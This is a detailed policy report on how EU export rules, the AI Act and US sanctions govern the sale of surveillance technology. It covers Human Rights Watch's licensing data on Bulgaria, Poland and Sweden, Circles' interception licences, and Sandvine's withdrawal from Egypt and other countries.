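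A catch-all clause covers unlisted products, but only if they are "cyber-surveillance items". These are products "specially designed" for the "covert surveillance" of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information or telecommunication systems. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), a product is "specially designed" if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its design, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is "covert" if people cannot objectively expect it. The product needs to perform only one of the four functions.

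| Product | Treatment under the Regulation |
|---|---|
| IMSI catchers and other interception systems | Listed |
| Systems that index traffic on a national internet network and map people's contacts | Listed |
| Systems that create, deliver or control spyware | Listed, but not the spyware code itself |
| Police software for searching intercepted communications | Listed |
| Tools for breaking locks or encryption | Listed |
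| Phone-extraction tools | Some listed, depending on the case |
| Facial recognition and location tracking | Unlisted; the catch-all may apply |
| Ordinary video cameras | Outside both the list and the catch-all |

Some of the entries are narrow. The guidelines exclude phone jammers because they don't collect data. Equipment that only blocks websites seems to fall outside the definition for the same reason, although censorship was the main purpose of Pakistan's first firewall.

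### Cameras and faces

The Council of the European Union says the catch-all doesn't cover cameras that film people in public, because they don't take their data from an information or telecommunication system. Human Rights Watch lists video surveillance among the products that the catch-all might cover, but the guidelines, which discuss it under the heading of potential items, rule it out. A whole system that combines cameras with AI could still qualify. Whether a safe city needs a licence may therefore depend on how the suppliers divide the work. A firm that sells only the cameras needs none under the catch-all, and a firm that sells the matching software needs one only if the software meets the definition.

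Facial recognition has many ordinary uses, such as checking a traveller's identity, so it doesn't automatically meet the definition. In the earlier invented example, an interior ministry orders face-matching software to detect forged passports at its airport. The traveller sees the camera, and the maker designed the product to verify identity. If the ministry later connects it to street cameras, the software's design purpose stays the same.

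Under the guidelines, surveillance in public places can count as covert if somebody diverts the data to a purpose that people weren't told about. That describes the ministry's conduct well. But it doesn't bring the export under control, because the rules also require that the maker designed the product mainly for covert surveillance. The biometric registers that the EU funded in Africa probably fall outside the controls for the same reason, since people know that they are giving their fingerprints and the stated purpose is identity papers.

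The Commission originally wanted to add its own list of cyber-surveillance items to Annex I, but the final Regulation has no such list, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter Into Force*. The Commission can now update Annex I only in line with international commitments, so adding facial recognition would normally require agreement in a body like Wassenaar first.

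A single member state can move faster by putting an unlisted product on a national control list for human rights reasons. Exporters in other member states then also need a licence for that product if their own authorities warn them about its intended use. One government could therefore start to control exports of facial recognition without waiting for 41 others, though other member states would still decide whether to warn their own exporters.

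### How the catch-all works

Suppose the company instead builds software that searches stored street footage for faces without people's knowledge. This is probably a cyber-surveillance item, but it doesn't automatically need a licence. The company needs one if its national authority tells it that the software is, or may be, intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. If the company knows of such an intention, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's official summary, leaves out these steps and describes a licence requirement for items "likely to be used for internal repression", which sounds much broader.

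A government can act on the possibility of misuse, but under the guidelines a company has to act only if it has "positive knowledge" that misuse is intended, and a theoretical risk isn't enough. Germany's export office warns companies, however, that deliberately avoiding such knowledge may count as having it.

The rule gives companies an incentive not to investigate their customers, because the more a company learns about its customer's riot police, the more likely it is to have to report its own sale. Human Rights Watch makes the same objection, that the clause leaves much of the work to exporters whose interests conflict with doing it. The guidelines encourage but don't require companies to look for warning signs, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance, earlier misuse of a similar product, or a buyer with ties to a repressive government.

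EU member states may require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion, and five have done so, according to the National Law Review. The same sale can therefore require a licence in one country but not in another.

The Regulation partly makes up for this by making governments exchange information. An authority that imposes a licence requirement should normally tell the others, which have 30 working days to review the case. The Commission publishes a notice that similar sales need a licence only if all member states agree, so one government can prevent publication. Before an office licenses a sale, it must check whether another member state has refused essentially the same sale to the same buyer and, if so, consult that state. It may still approve the sale if it explains why, so Bulgaria could license a sale to a ministry that Germany had turned down.

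SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thinks the catch-all could help close gaps in the listed controls. The catch-all's main advantage is speed, because an authority can stop a new product before diplomats have agreed on how to describe it. But the authority has to know about the sale first. It learns about sales of listed products when companies apply for export licences, whereas an unlisted product may leave the country without any official checking the customer.

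### Routes the Regulation leaves open

Export rules cover direct sales from the EU better than any other route. "Export" includes sending software electronically and doesn't depend on who pays, so an aid project that ships a listed phone-extraction tool from Sweden to Morocco needs a licence just as a commercial sale would.

A firm in the EU that arranges a sale between two non-EU countries is a broker under the Regulation. Brokers need a licence for listed items only if they know, or the authorities warn them, that the items may be used for weapons of mass destruction, military purposes in a country under an arms embargo, or illegally exported arms. Because the risk of repression doesn't trigger this requirement, an EU reseller could arrange for an American phone-extraction tool to go from Lebanon to Morocco without a brokering licence, unless national law required one. This resembles how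 Morocco's police got their software, although the reseller in that case was French-Lebanese and the reports don't say where the goods were shipped from.

Training has the same gap. The Regulation counts instruction as "technical assistance", which needs a licence only for the same weapons-related purposes. It also exempts assistance that member states' authorities give as part of their official tasks. Spain's Guardia Civil could therefore teach Moroccan intelligence officers to infect phones without needing an EU licence for the training. The exemption is understandable, because a state would have trouble licensing its own police impartially, but it means that a company selling spyware faces more formal scrutiny than a police force that teaches officers how to spy.

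### What a licence does and doesn't control

When assessing an application, the licensing office must "take into account all relevant considerations", including international obligations, foreign policy, the intended use and the risk that the product will end up with somebody else. It must also take into account the considerations in the EU's 2008 Common Position on arms exports. As Human Rights Watch explains, the Common Position requires governments to refuse a licence where there is a "clear risk" of use for internal repression. But for dual-use products, the Regulation makes repression a factor to weigh. Under its preamble, authorities should consider this risk "in particular" for cyber-surveillance items.

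A licensing office could conclude that a buyer will probably use a tool against journalists, decide that good relations matter more, and still claim to have followed the article. The article also lets a strict office refuse a sale without proving that the buyer intends abuse. Because the wording fits both outcomes, only records of actual decisions can show whether licences for repressive governments are rare or routine.

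The controls mostly end at delivery. For an individual licence, the buyer normally signs a statement of how it will use the product, though the office may waive this. The licence usually lasts up to two years. The office can suspend or revoke it, but that only stops further shipments. Exporters must keep their records for at least five years, and national authorities can have powers to enter exporters' premises. No article requires anyone to check what the police do with the product. Member states must set penalties for breaking the Regulation, but an exporter that told the truth in its application doesn't break it when its customer later lies.

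Licensing offices have some leverage over software that they lack over hardware. Sending software abroad is an export, so a major update or renewal may need a new licensing decision, depending on the product and the terms of the original licence. An office that learned of abuse could refuse to license the next update, which would matter most for phone-extraction tools.

The EU's corporate due diligence directive requires companies to look for human rights harm connected with their business. According to Human Rights Watch, however, it covers dual-use items only up to the licensing stage, so the company's duty ends before the customer starts using the product.

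### The AI Act and the export of banned systems

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in border control. The Act's scope provision, *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), covers companies that supply AI in the EU and organisations based there that use it. It also covers foreign companies and users if the system's output is used in the EU. A European company that sells a banned system only to a foreign police force falls into none of these groups if nobody uses the system's output in the EU.

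The European Parliament tried to extend the AI Act to providers supplying banned systems outside the EU, if the provider or distributor was located inside the EU. The amendment was part of a package the Parliament adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The Parliament reasoned that systems the EU considers unacceptable at home are equally unacceptable elsewhere, because they do the same damage to fundamental rights.

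The amendment applied only to banned systems, so companies would still have been free to export high-risk ones, a category that includes much police and border technology. The Parliament then negotiated the final law with the member states, and its new position, adopted in March 2024, replaced the June amendments (European Parliament, 2024, footnote). The final Act doesn't include the export clause.

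During the AI Act negotiations, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* called this a "flagrant double-standard". Amnesty pointed out that companies based in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had made systems used in China's surveillance of Uyghurs, and that Israeli police used a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem. The Dual-Use Regulation controls exports, but its definition of covert surveillance excludes many of the systems the AI Act covers. If it covered them, there would be a reasonable case for leaving exports to it, since the AI Act mainly regulates products and their use inside the EU.

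Under the EU's AI Act, who operates a system matters more than who made it. If a member state's border police ran AI detection software on a drone off Mauritania, they would be a user based in the EU, so the Act could apply unless the use fell under the national security exclusion. If they gave the drone to Mauritania's coastguard, the user would be Mauritanian and the Act would normally no longer apply.

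artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 22* describes a case that might bring a foreign system back under the Act, in which an organisation in the EU contracts out work involving AI to a foreign operator. A European border agency that paid a foreign firm to analyse images and then used the results would probably be covered. Article 2 makes a further exception for foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police under an international agreement, provided their country offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

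The strict duties aren't in force for border systems inside the EU yet either. Mondaq's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act* reports that the duties for high-risk systems, including those for border management, have been postponed to December 2027. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control* (Rinaldi and Teo, 2025) points out that the Act's preamble says such systems need special care because people at borders are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions. Migrants whom police arrest in Nouakchott are in the same position, but the Act protects only those who reach Spain.

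### American controls and voluntary texts

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's catch-all clause for surveillance. Its controls on cyber-surveillance cover only the items on the multilateral lists, which the EU controls too, according to the law firm Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*. A 2024 American proposal sought to control exports of facial recognition, but Akin, writing after the EU published its guidelines in October 2024, mentions no such control in force. The United States also has older, separate limits on police equipment, such as the ban on sales to China since 1989. The Entity List can restrict sales to an individual buyer even if the product isn't on a control list.

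Several voluntary texts cover more than export law does but have less force. A government that ignores them breaks a political promise but faces no legal penalty. The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative concerns licensing, and the Pall Mall Process deals with the trade in commercial hacking tools such as spyware. The 2023 guiding principles on government use of surveillance technology come closest to regulating downstream use because they address how governments themselves behave, but a government that wants to watch protesters with cameras has little reason to adopt them. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it.

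| Text | Whom it binds | Products and routes | Use after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Nobody legally; 42 governments take part | Listed weapons and dual-use items | Left to each government |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation, list | Exporters and licensing offices in the EU | Six kinds of surveillance product; exports, but no repression test for brokering or training | Offices can revoke a licence but need not check on the user |
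| EU Dual-Use Regulation, catch-all | The same | Unlisted products designed for covert surveillance | The same |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers to the EU market and users based in the EU | AI systems in the EU; most exports fall outside | Only if the user is based in the EU or the output is used there |
| US export controls | Exporters of American goods | Multilaterally listed cyber-surveillance items | The Entity List can restrict further sales |
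| Voluntary principles and codes | Nobody legally | Government use, licensing or hacking tools, depending on the text | No penalty for misuse |

### Do norms come before enforcement?

Defenders of these texts can argue that officials cannot enforce an unwritten standard. Before 2012, the EU's control list had no entry for the kind of interception equipment Gaddafi used, so a licensing office that objected to it had little basis for doing so. Today, interception systems need a licence, and the 2021 Regulation tells officials to consider repression. After it passed, a statement published in Scoop's *New EU Dual Use Export Control Rules Finally Adopted* criticised its shortcomings but called for treating it as a "minimum baseline". On this view, the rules give campaigners, journalists and courts a standard to hold governments to, and each scandal makes the next version stricter.

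The history of the list supports part of this argument. Governments listed interception tools and spyware in response to well-documented scandals, but the EU still does not list facial recognition, despite a comparable scandal in Xinjiang. Negotiators also dropped the Commission's list of surveillance items from the Dual-Use Regulation and the Parliament's export ban from the AI Act.

Weak rules can also help companies defend themselves, as American firms did when the Associated Press asked about their sales to Chinese police. If a law covers only some dangerous products, a company can sell the others and truthfully say that it obeyed the law. A standard meant as a first step may make the next one harder to justify, because the industry can cite it as evidence that governments have already dealt with the problem.

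The EU now has a chance to revise the Regulation. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced an overall evaluation in June. The public consultation closed on 15 October, according to *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The evaluation will examine whether the rules have protected fundamental rights and whether they have burdened legitimate trade or hurt the competitiveness of European companies, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The Commission has until September 2028 to complete it.

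Human Rights Watch wants exporters to publish their risk assessments and to notify governments when they find evidence that a listed product may be misused. It also wants governments or companies to offer a remedy to people harmed by exported technology. Sellers would then face greater consequences for abuse, but these changes would not give a licensing office the right to inspect the end user's equipment.

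## What export licence records show about EU controls

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a licensing office approve a sale despite a risk of repression, so its effect depends on how national offices decide individual cases. For its May 2026 report, *Looking the Other Way*, Human Rights Watch asked the authorities of all 27 member states for the licensing figures they had already sent to the European Commission, and seven countries provided data. In June the organisation published findings from licence documents for one company, Circles. These documents list products and customers that the official figures leave out.

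### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 of the Regulation requires the Commission to publish an annual report on export controls. For dual-use goods in general, the report must give the number and value of licences "by types of items and by destinations". For surveillance products, it must cover the applications received for each item, the member state that handled them, the destinations, and the decisions. The report doesn't have to name companies or individual products.

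Legislators wanted outsiders to use this information. Markéta Gregorová, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told a debate in March 2021 that journalists and campaign groups had always played a crucial role in identifying problem companies. "We now free their hands with the new transparency provisions," she said. A reader of the law might therefore expect the published data to list individual licence decisions, such as "Poland, interception systems, Rwanda, approved".

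In January 2024 EU governments approved the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines setting out the methodology for data gathering and processing* (2024), which the Commission then issued as a recommendation. Under these guidelines, licensing offices report destinations separately from types of product. In its annual report, the Commission publishes decisions on surveillance items only as totals for the whole EU.

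Experts from the member states' export control authorities drafted the guidelines in a group chaired by the Commission's trade department. The licensing offices therefore helped decide how much the public would learn about their decisions, though Human Rights Watch mainly blames the Commission for this reading of Article 26.

The guidelines separate products from destinations because a table combining them "would very likely lead to significant violations of exporters confidentiality" or could undercut refusals. The Commission told Human Rights Watch (2026) that only a few companies exported such items when it adopted the guidelines, so detailed figures might reveal who they were.

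Human Rights Watch replies that the figures contain no company names and that EU statistics law protects only data that identify a company or person. But the law also covers indirect identification. If a country is known to have only one maker of interception systems, a figure for its interception exports identifies that maker.

The confidentiality argument still doesn't justify separating all the data. Article 26 already lets member states take commercial secrets into account when they send their figures, so an office could withhold a single revealing line and report the rest. Companies could also have objected when the Commission consulted on the guidelines in 2023. According to the Commission, most of the 21 responses came from business and industry associations, with some from NGOs and research organisations. Human Rights Watch found no concern about commercial secrecy in the Commission's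 summary of the responses.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for refusals, because rival sellers would learn from a published refusal that a particular ministry is looking for spyware. But this is a reason to hide the destinations of refused sales, not approved ones.

The public gets less information about exports of surveillance equipment than about exports of other dual-use goods. For dual-use goods as a whole, the guidelines' model tables show the number and value of individual licences each member state granted for each destination. For surveillance products, the tables list the countries for which exporters applied for licences, whether or not the licensing authority approved the sale.

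### Why four tables hide a sale

Each national office fills in four tables on surveillance products. The tables list the number of applications by product type, the number of applications by destination, the total number of licences granted, and the total number of refusals with their value in euros.

Suppose a small member state receives four export licence applications in a year, two for interception systems and two for intrusion software, which is used to create or control spyware. The destinations are Egypt, Japan, Norway and Vietnam, and the licensing office refuses one application. In a simpler year, all four applications are for interception systems and the office approves them all.

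| What the office reports | First year | Simpler year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications by product | 2 interception systems, 2 intrusion software | 4 interception systems |
| Applications by destination | Egypt 1, Japan 1, Norway 1, Vietnam 1 | Egypt 1, Japan 1, Norway 1, Vietnam 1 |
| Licences granted | 3 | 4 |
| Refusals | 1 | 0 |
| Sets of decisions that fit these tables | 24 | 1 |

In the first year, there are six ways to match the products with the destinations, and any of the four applications could be the one refused, which makes 24 possibilities. Egypt gets a licence for intrusion software in nine of them, a licence for an interception system in another nine, and no licence in the remaining six. A journalist with all four tables still couldn't tell which of these happened.

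Poland's export licence figures for 2023 showed applications for only one type of product, telecommunications interception systems, and no refusals. Poland must therefore have approved an interception system for every destination listed. Rwanda was on the list, so Human Rights Watch could conclude that Poland had licensed an interception system for Rwanda.

The deduction leaves slight doubt, because an application that was not refused could be pending or withdrawn. Across the EU, offices received 320 applications in 2024 but reported only 306 decisions. However, Poland's economic development ministry confirmed in its reply that it had issued the licence.

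Readers can work backwards like this only when a country exports a narrow range of products. Germany and Italy probably license several kinds of product to many buyers, so readers could infer much less even if those countries released their tables. Once the Commission adds the national tables together, readers can no longer pick out Poland's exports from the EU total.

The tables also give a euro value only for refusals, so the public can learn how much business the controls blocked but not how much they allowed.

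### Who answered

The seven countries that provided data were Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Eight licensing authorities, those of Austria, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and the Belgian regions of Brussels and Flanders, said they had reported no surveillance exports to the Commission in the past five years. Authorities refused another 11 requests, and France didn't answer. These figures cover only 26 countries, since Belgium counts twice.

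The Netherlands and Slovenia asked the Commission how to handle appeals from Human Rights Watch. The Commission sent them wording for their refusals, and both used it almost verbatim. The Dutch authorities refused the request even though the responsible ministry publishes a version of the data on its website.

The Commission also refused to release the national figures. It argued that they were confidential, that they concerned decisions still under way, and that the member states had sent them through an encrypted system. The last reason is weak, because encrypting data for transfer doesn't make it sensitive. Some countries cited trade secrets or harm to their international relations. But the tables that the seven countries released contain only totals and two-letter destination codes, with no company names or technical details.

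Fourteen member states sent the Commission surveillance data for each of 2022 and 2023, so the replies cover only about half of the EU's members. Those that refused or didn't answer include France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which Human Rights Watch counts among Europe's largest exporters. The Record's *European countries are exporting surveillance tech* reports that Bulgaria was a top exporter. Bulgaria was prominent among the countries that answered, but its exports can't be compared with Germany's or Italy's without their data. Bulgaria's ministry also released more useful data than most.

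The replies are good evidence that several EU countries license surveillance exports to governments with long records of abuse. Human Rights Watch identified more than two dozen such destinations, and data from the large exporters could only add to that number. The replies can't show what share of all EU surveillance exports goes to these governments.

### Azerbaijan and Rwanda

Bulgaria listed the countries for which it had granted licences, not just those for which companies had applied. Between 2020 and 2023 it granted licences for 21 countries, including Azerbaijan, Jordan, Morocco, Serbia, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. For Azerbaijan in 2022, the data show a licence for intrusion software, interception systems or both.

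Researchers had already documented that Azerbaijan's authorities used both kinds of technology against journalists and civil society, so the Bulgarian office could have known about the risk when it approved the export. Bulgaria's minister of economy and industry replied that the country doesn't allow exports that contradict its human rights commitments, and described a policy of "zero tolerance for abuses". The ministry wouldn't discuss the Azerbaijani exports because of commercial secrecy. Without the office's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it judged the risk small, relied on a promise from the buyer or didn't seriously consider the question.

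Poland's ministry gave a fuller answer, saying that several agencies assess whether a buyer might use dual-use goods to violate human rights and that for the sale to Rwanda "no such risk was identified". This is a stronger claim than saying the sale was legal, since the law would have allowed it despite a risk.

That claim is hard to accept without more detail. Rwanda's government has a record of spying on journalists and exiled opponents, including with Pegasus since at least 2017, and a 2013 law lets the authorities intercept communications with little legal oversight. The data don't identify the end user, so it may have been an agency that took no part in this surveillance. But the risk would remain unless that agency were very isolated from the rest of the state.

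Newspapers have reported further cases from the same data. Ara's *EU states export surveillance technology to countries that violate human rights* names Somalia, Egypt and Iraq as destinations for Czech surveillance products. It also lists Somalia among Bulgaria's customers, although Somalia isn't on the Bulgarian list that Human Rights Watch published.

### What the Circles documents add

In May, Human Rights Watch could not identify the Bulgarian company that had the licence for Azerbaijan. Circles was an obvious candidate, because it exports interception technology from Bulgaria and belongs to the same group as NSO, the maker of Pegasus. In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported on Circles' one-year licences from 2018 to 2023. The licences covered 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Jordan, Morocco, Serbia and the UAE. The customers were intelligence services, military and police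 bodies, regional governments and private companies.

The documents describe four products, which together let an operator locate a phone, listen to its calls and read its traffic.

| Product | What the licence documents describe |
|---|---|
| Landmark | Software for intelligence work based on the location of mobile phone users |
| VOLE | Remote interception of incoming and outgoing calls, with the location of both parties |
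| Saphire | Sends a command to a mobile operator to give a chosen device a new internet address, probably so that its traffic can be intercepted |
| Pixcell | An IMSI catcher that captures calls, messages and internet data from nearby phones |

VOLE most likely exploits SS7, the signalling system that telephone companies use to connect calls and find each other's customers. Someone with access to it can locate a phone or redirect its calls. Because this happens inside the network, the phone would probably hold no trace. For such products, licence documents may be the best evidence available to outsiders, since the forensic method that exposed Cellebrite's customers wouldn't work.

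Human Rights Watch checked the documents' metadata and found that their export codes matched those in the data the Bulgarian ministry had released, which is strong evidence that the documents are genuine. Circles didn't respond to four letters.

The documents show that Bulgaria permitted these exports, but not that Circles delivered anything. A company may get a licence and then lose the contract, ship only part of the order, or send equipment for a demonstration and take it back. Even after delivery, an agency may leave the system in storage. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Circles made sales to three agencies in the UAE, including a spy agency. Human Rights Watch reviewed licence documents for the same country and describes only licences.

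The distinction between licences and shipments also affects the May report, in which Human Rights Watch wrote that Bulgarian and Polish companies had "exported" products to Azerbaijan and Rwanda. The data behind both claims record only licences. The products were probably shipped, because a company has little reason to apply for a licence for a deal it doesn't expect to complete, but the data don't prove it.

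A licence may also name a country other than the one where the police will use the product. The guidelines define "destination" as the country of the consignee, who receives the shipment, and "final destination" as the country of the end user. Equipment for Moroccan police that goes through a reseller in Lebanon could therefore appear in the statistics under Lebanon. Circles also had licences for exports to NSO and its parent company in Israel, and the published account doesn't show where those products ended up.

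In November 2021 Israel reportedly shortened its list of approved buyers of cyber products. Five of the countries on Circles' Bulgarian licences (Jordan, Mexico, Morocco, Serbia and the UAE) were not on the new list. The NSO group, which includes Circles, had companies in both Israel and Bulgaria, so it could still apply to the Bulgarian office for a licence to supply a customer no longer on Israel's list. Human Rights Watch doesn't date the licences by country, so its account doesn't show whether Circles used Bulgaria this way after 2021.

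Zach Campbell, who led the research for Human Rights Watch, said the Commission had evidence of such licensing and appeared to have taken no action. The Commission answered that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports". Member states do sign the licences, but this doesn't answer the criticism of the annual report, which the Commission writes under rules whose drafting it chaired.

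The Commission's spokesperson told The Record that cyber-surveillance items can't leave the EU without a licence. This is true only of listed items, because the catch-all clause for unlisted items doesn't apply automatically.

### Phone-extraction tools from Sweden

The Swedish case is the reverse of the Bulgarian one, with signs of deliveries but almost no licensing data. MSAB, the Swedish company whose XRY phone-extraction tool the EU bought for Morocco's police, sells such tools worldwide. According to a commercial trade database that Human Rights Watch consulted, MSAB has exported them to India every year since 2023.

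Sweden's licensing authority, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP), gave Human Rights Watch only one of the four tables for each year and said that this was all it had sent to the Commission. It reported no applications or licences for surveillance products in 2023 and withheld the figures for 2022.

The ISP gave two explanations. It said it leaves some information out "due to secrecy reasons", as Article 26 allows. It also said MSAB's tools may not count as cyber-surveillance items at all, because the definition covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. An officer needs the phone in hand to use an extraction tool, so the owner usually knows that the police have it.

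The ISP's reading of the definition is reasonable, but it fits some uses badly. Slaviša Milanov knew that Serbian police had his phone, since he had left it at the station's reception, but not that they were copying its contents. The reporting guidelines also list "forensic tools/investigative" as a category of surveillance product, so EU governments expected at least some such tools to appear in the figures. If another member state counts its extraction tools and Sweden doesn't, the totals will understate the trade and the two countries' figures won't be comparable.

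Sweden's answer leaves open whether MSAB had a licence to ship the tools, because a product can need one under a different entry on the control list, such as the one for code-breaking equipment. The Commission might then count the product among ordinary telecommunications and information security goods, where readers couldn't identify it as a phone-extraction tool. Member states granted 4,405 individual licences for such goods in 2024.

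Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used MSAB's products against critics. It chose India because the authorities there have been implicated in hacking the devices of activists and journalists since at least 2019. The case is therefore evidence of a gap in reporting, but it shows only a risk that the products could be misused.

### Few refusals

The European Commission published the official figures for 2024 in June 2026, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Companies applied to export surveillance products to 71 destinations. Of the 320 applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. The other 23 were for everything else, including phone-extraction tools and any unlisted products, such as facial recognition, that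 a licensing office had brought under the catch-all clause. The clause therefore produced very few applications that year.

| Surveillance products, all EU | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Refusals | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The shares in the last row are calculated from the other two rows. Licences fell by 11% and refusals by about a third, although the Commission describes the number of licences as rather stable and sees an end to the rise that began in 2020. There were so few refusals that one rejected buyer with several applications could account for much of that drop.

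Licensing offices seem to treat surveillance products with more caution than other dual-use goods and refuse them more often, although they still approve more than 19 of every 20 applications they decide. For other dual-use goods, member states reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, a refusal rate of about 2.6%. The comparison is rough, because some of the 487 refusals may concern other types of licence.

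This approval rate is weak evidence that the offices are lax, because exporters that expect a refusal may never apply. A strict office and one that approves everything could therefore publish the same totals.

Better data could help to separate the two. If applications to export to Azerbaijan stopped after an office refused one, deterrence would be a plausible explanation, whereas a steady flow of approvals would count against it. Checking this would require a single table of products, destinations and decisions covering several years. Human Rights Watch also wants the reasons for each decision, the end user and the exporter's name, which would let researchers check an office's judgement against what was publicly known about the buyer.

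Licence figures leave out sales that nobody declared. A company may break the law by shipping a product without a licence, or it may decide the rules don't cover the product. Member states recorded 270 breaches of dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties. These totals cover all dual-use goods, from nuclear equipment to lasers, and the Commission doesn't say how many involved surveillance. The increase might mean that more companies broke the rules or that authorities caught more of them.

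The authorities also carried out 1,353 audits to check whether exporters were following the rules. An audit might find an undeclared shipment, but it wouldn't show how a police force in Kigali or Baku used the product. Licence records can't show this either, because the licensing office makes its decision before the police have the equipment.

Late publication also makes the figures less useful. Under the guidelines, the Commission aims to publish each report in the first half of the following year, but the 2024 data came out a year later than that. Bulgaria's licences for Circles lasted one year each, so any similar licence from 2024 would have expired before the public saw even the total that included it.

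### The state of the evaluation in late 2026

The consultations for the Commission's evaluation of the Regulation are over. The targeted survey for specialists closed on 11 September, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, about a month before the public consultation did. The Commission will next assess the responses and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council.

Yang (2026), in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review*, reports that the Commission trade official Denis Redonnet said the review would examine controls on surveillance technology. The Commission also aims to get faster, better data from member states. Faster figures would help, but if the tables continue to list products and destinations separately, the public still won't be able to tell which products exporters have applied to sell to a particular country, such as Azerbaijan.

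The Commission could change this without a new law, because the separation comes from non-binding guidelines that provide for their own revision. It would need the cooperation of the national offices that helped write them. Human Rights Watch and its partners are meanwhile setting up their own monitoring, with repeated requests to every member state and research in the countries that receive the technology. They will depend on the same authorities for the licence data, but local research could show whether the equipment arrived and whom the police used it to watch, which a licence can't show.

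## What happened when sanctions and court rulings hit sellers

Sanctions and lawsuits usually come after researchers have documented abuse, so they can compare what sellers and buyers did before and after. Buyers' reactions are harder to learn about, although they matter more to the people under surveillance.

### Sandvine leaves 56 countries

Sandvine, the Canadian company behind Pakistan's first firewall, also supplied Egypt. Qurium (2020), a Swedish foundation that protects news sites from attack, found that some Egyptians who tried to open blocked sites received forged packets that signalled their browsers to end the connection. The packets' identification numbers pointed to Sandvine's equipment. Qurium estimated that this equipment cut about three-quarters of the connections to blocked sites on TE-Data, an internet service of the national telephone company. According to BNN Bloomberg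 (2024), a Bloomberg News investigation in 2020 revealed that Sandvine also had deals with Belarus, Eritrea, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan.

The United States put Sandvine on its Entity List on 27 February 2024. In the Federal Register (2024), the US government's gazette, it justified the listing by accusing the Egyptian government of using Sandvine's technology to block news and target political actors and human rights activists. Anyone who wanted to supply Sandvine with goods covered by American export rules now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. A listing therefore mainly restricts what a company can buy and doesn't forbid foreign governments to buy its products.

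Sandvine changed course within seven months, announcing on 19 September that it would work only in democracies because its earlier legal and technical responses to abuse had not been enough. It had already left 32 countries and was leaving another 24. AppLogic Networks, as Sandvine was later named, published the undertaking, which set end dates of 31 March 2025 for Egyptian government customers and 31 December 2025 for its other Egyptian customers.

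On 21 October 2024 the United States removed Sandvine from the Entity List. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote of the agencies on the committee that runs the list, while adding one takes a majority. In *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the case as proof that a listing can change how a company behaves, and promised to monitor whether Sandvine kept its commitments.

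The timing weakened American leverage because Sandvine still had five months to serve the government whose conduct had led to the listing. The committee could have listed Sandvine again if it broke its promise, but only after discovering the breach. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) credited campaigners and targeted sanctions with changing the company, and warned against removing other companies from the list too early.

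Reform was expensive for Sandvine. The countries it had left or was leaving accounted for about 45% of its 2023 revenue (CTV News, *Waterloo, Ont. tech company Sandvine granted court order*, 2024). By November it expected revenue to fall by half compared with 2023, and it owed $431.8 million in secured debt (McIntyre, *Sandvine files for bankruptcy protection after U.S. blacklist sinks revenue*, 2024). Its lenders took control of the company from the American private equity firm Francisco Partners.

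The two percentages are close, which suggests the exits explain much of the expected fall. But Sandvine was still serving 24 of those countries at the time, so it may have lost business elsewhere too. The debt also made the company unusually vulnerable. A seller without lenders to repay might have accepted lower sales and kept its customers in Cairo.

Sandvine emerged from insolvency in March 2025 as AppLogic Networks, with new owners and a new chief executive. In a letter to Access Now, AppLogic Networks (2026) listed 24 measures, of which the most useful concern the product itself. Customers now need a specific licence for functions that block or redirect traffic, so the company can sell a network tool without them. Where possible, redirected traffic also carries identifiers for the equipment and the customer. These measures matter because a redirect can send a person's browser to a page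 that infects the phone, and American officials had linked Sandvine's products to the misuse of spyware. The Citizen Lab wanted Cellebrite to add a similar customer identifier to its tools.

AppLogic says it has also turned down some sales after human rights checks. In November 2026 it became a full member of the Global Network Initiative, a forum of companies, investors, academics and rights groups (Legorreta, 2026, *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency*). Membership suggests that it has kept talking to its critics, but doesn't prove that it left Egypt completely.

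### Egypt's blocked websites

AppLogic Networks announced in January 2026 that Sandvine had completed its exit from more than 20 non-democracies on the last day of 2025. In February, 11 rights groups and news organisations asked for evidence. In their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), they reported at least 630 blocked websites in Egypt. They asked what equipment remained there, how the company was making it unusable, and what the company would do for people harmed by the censorship.

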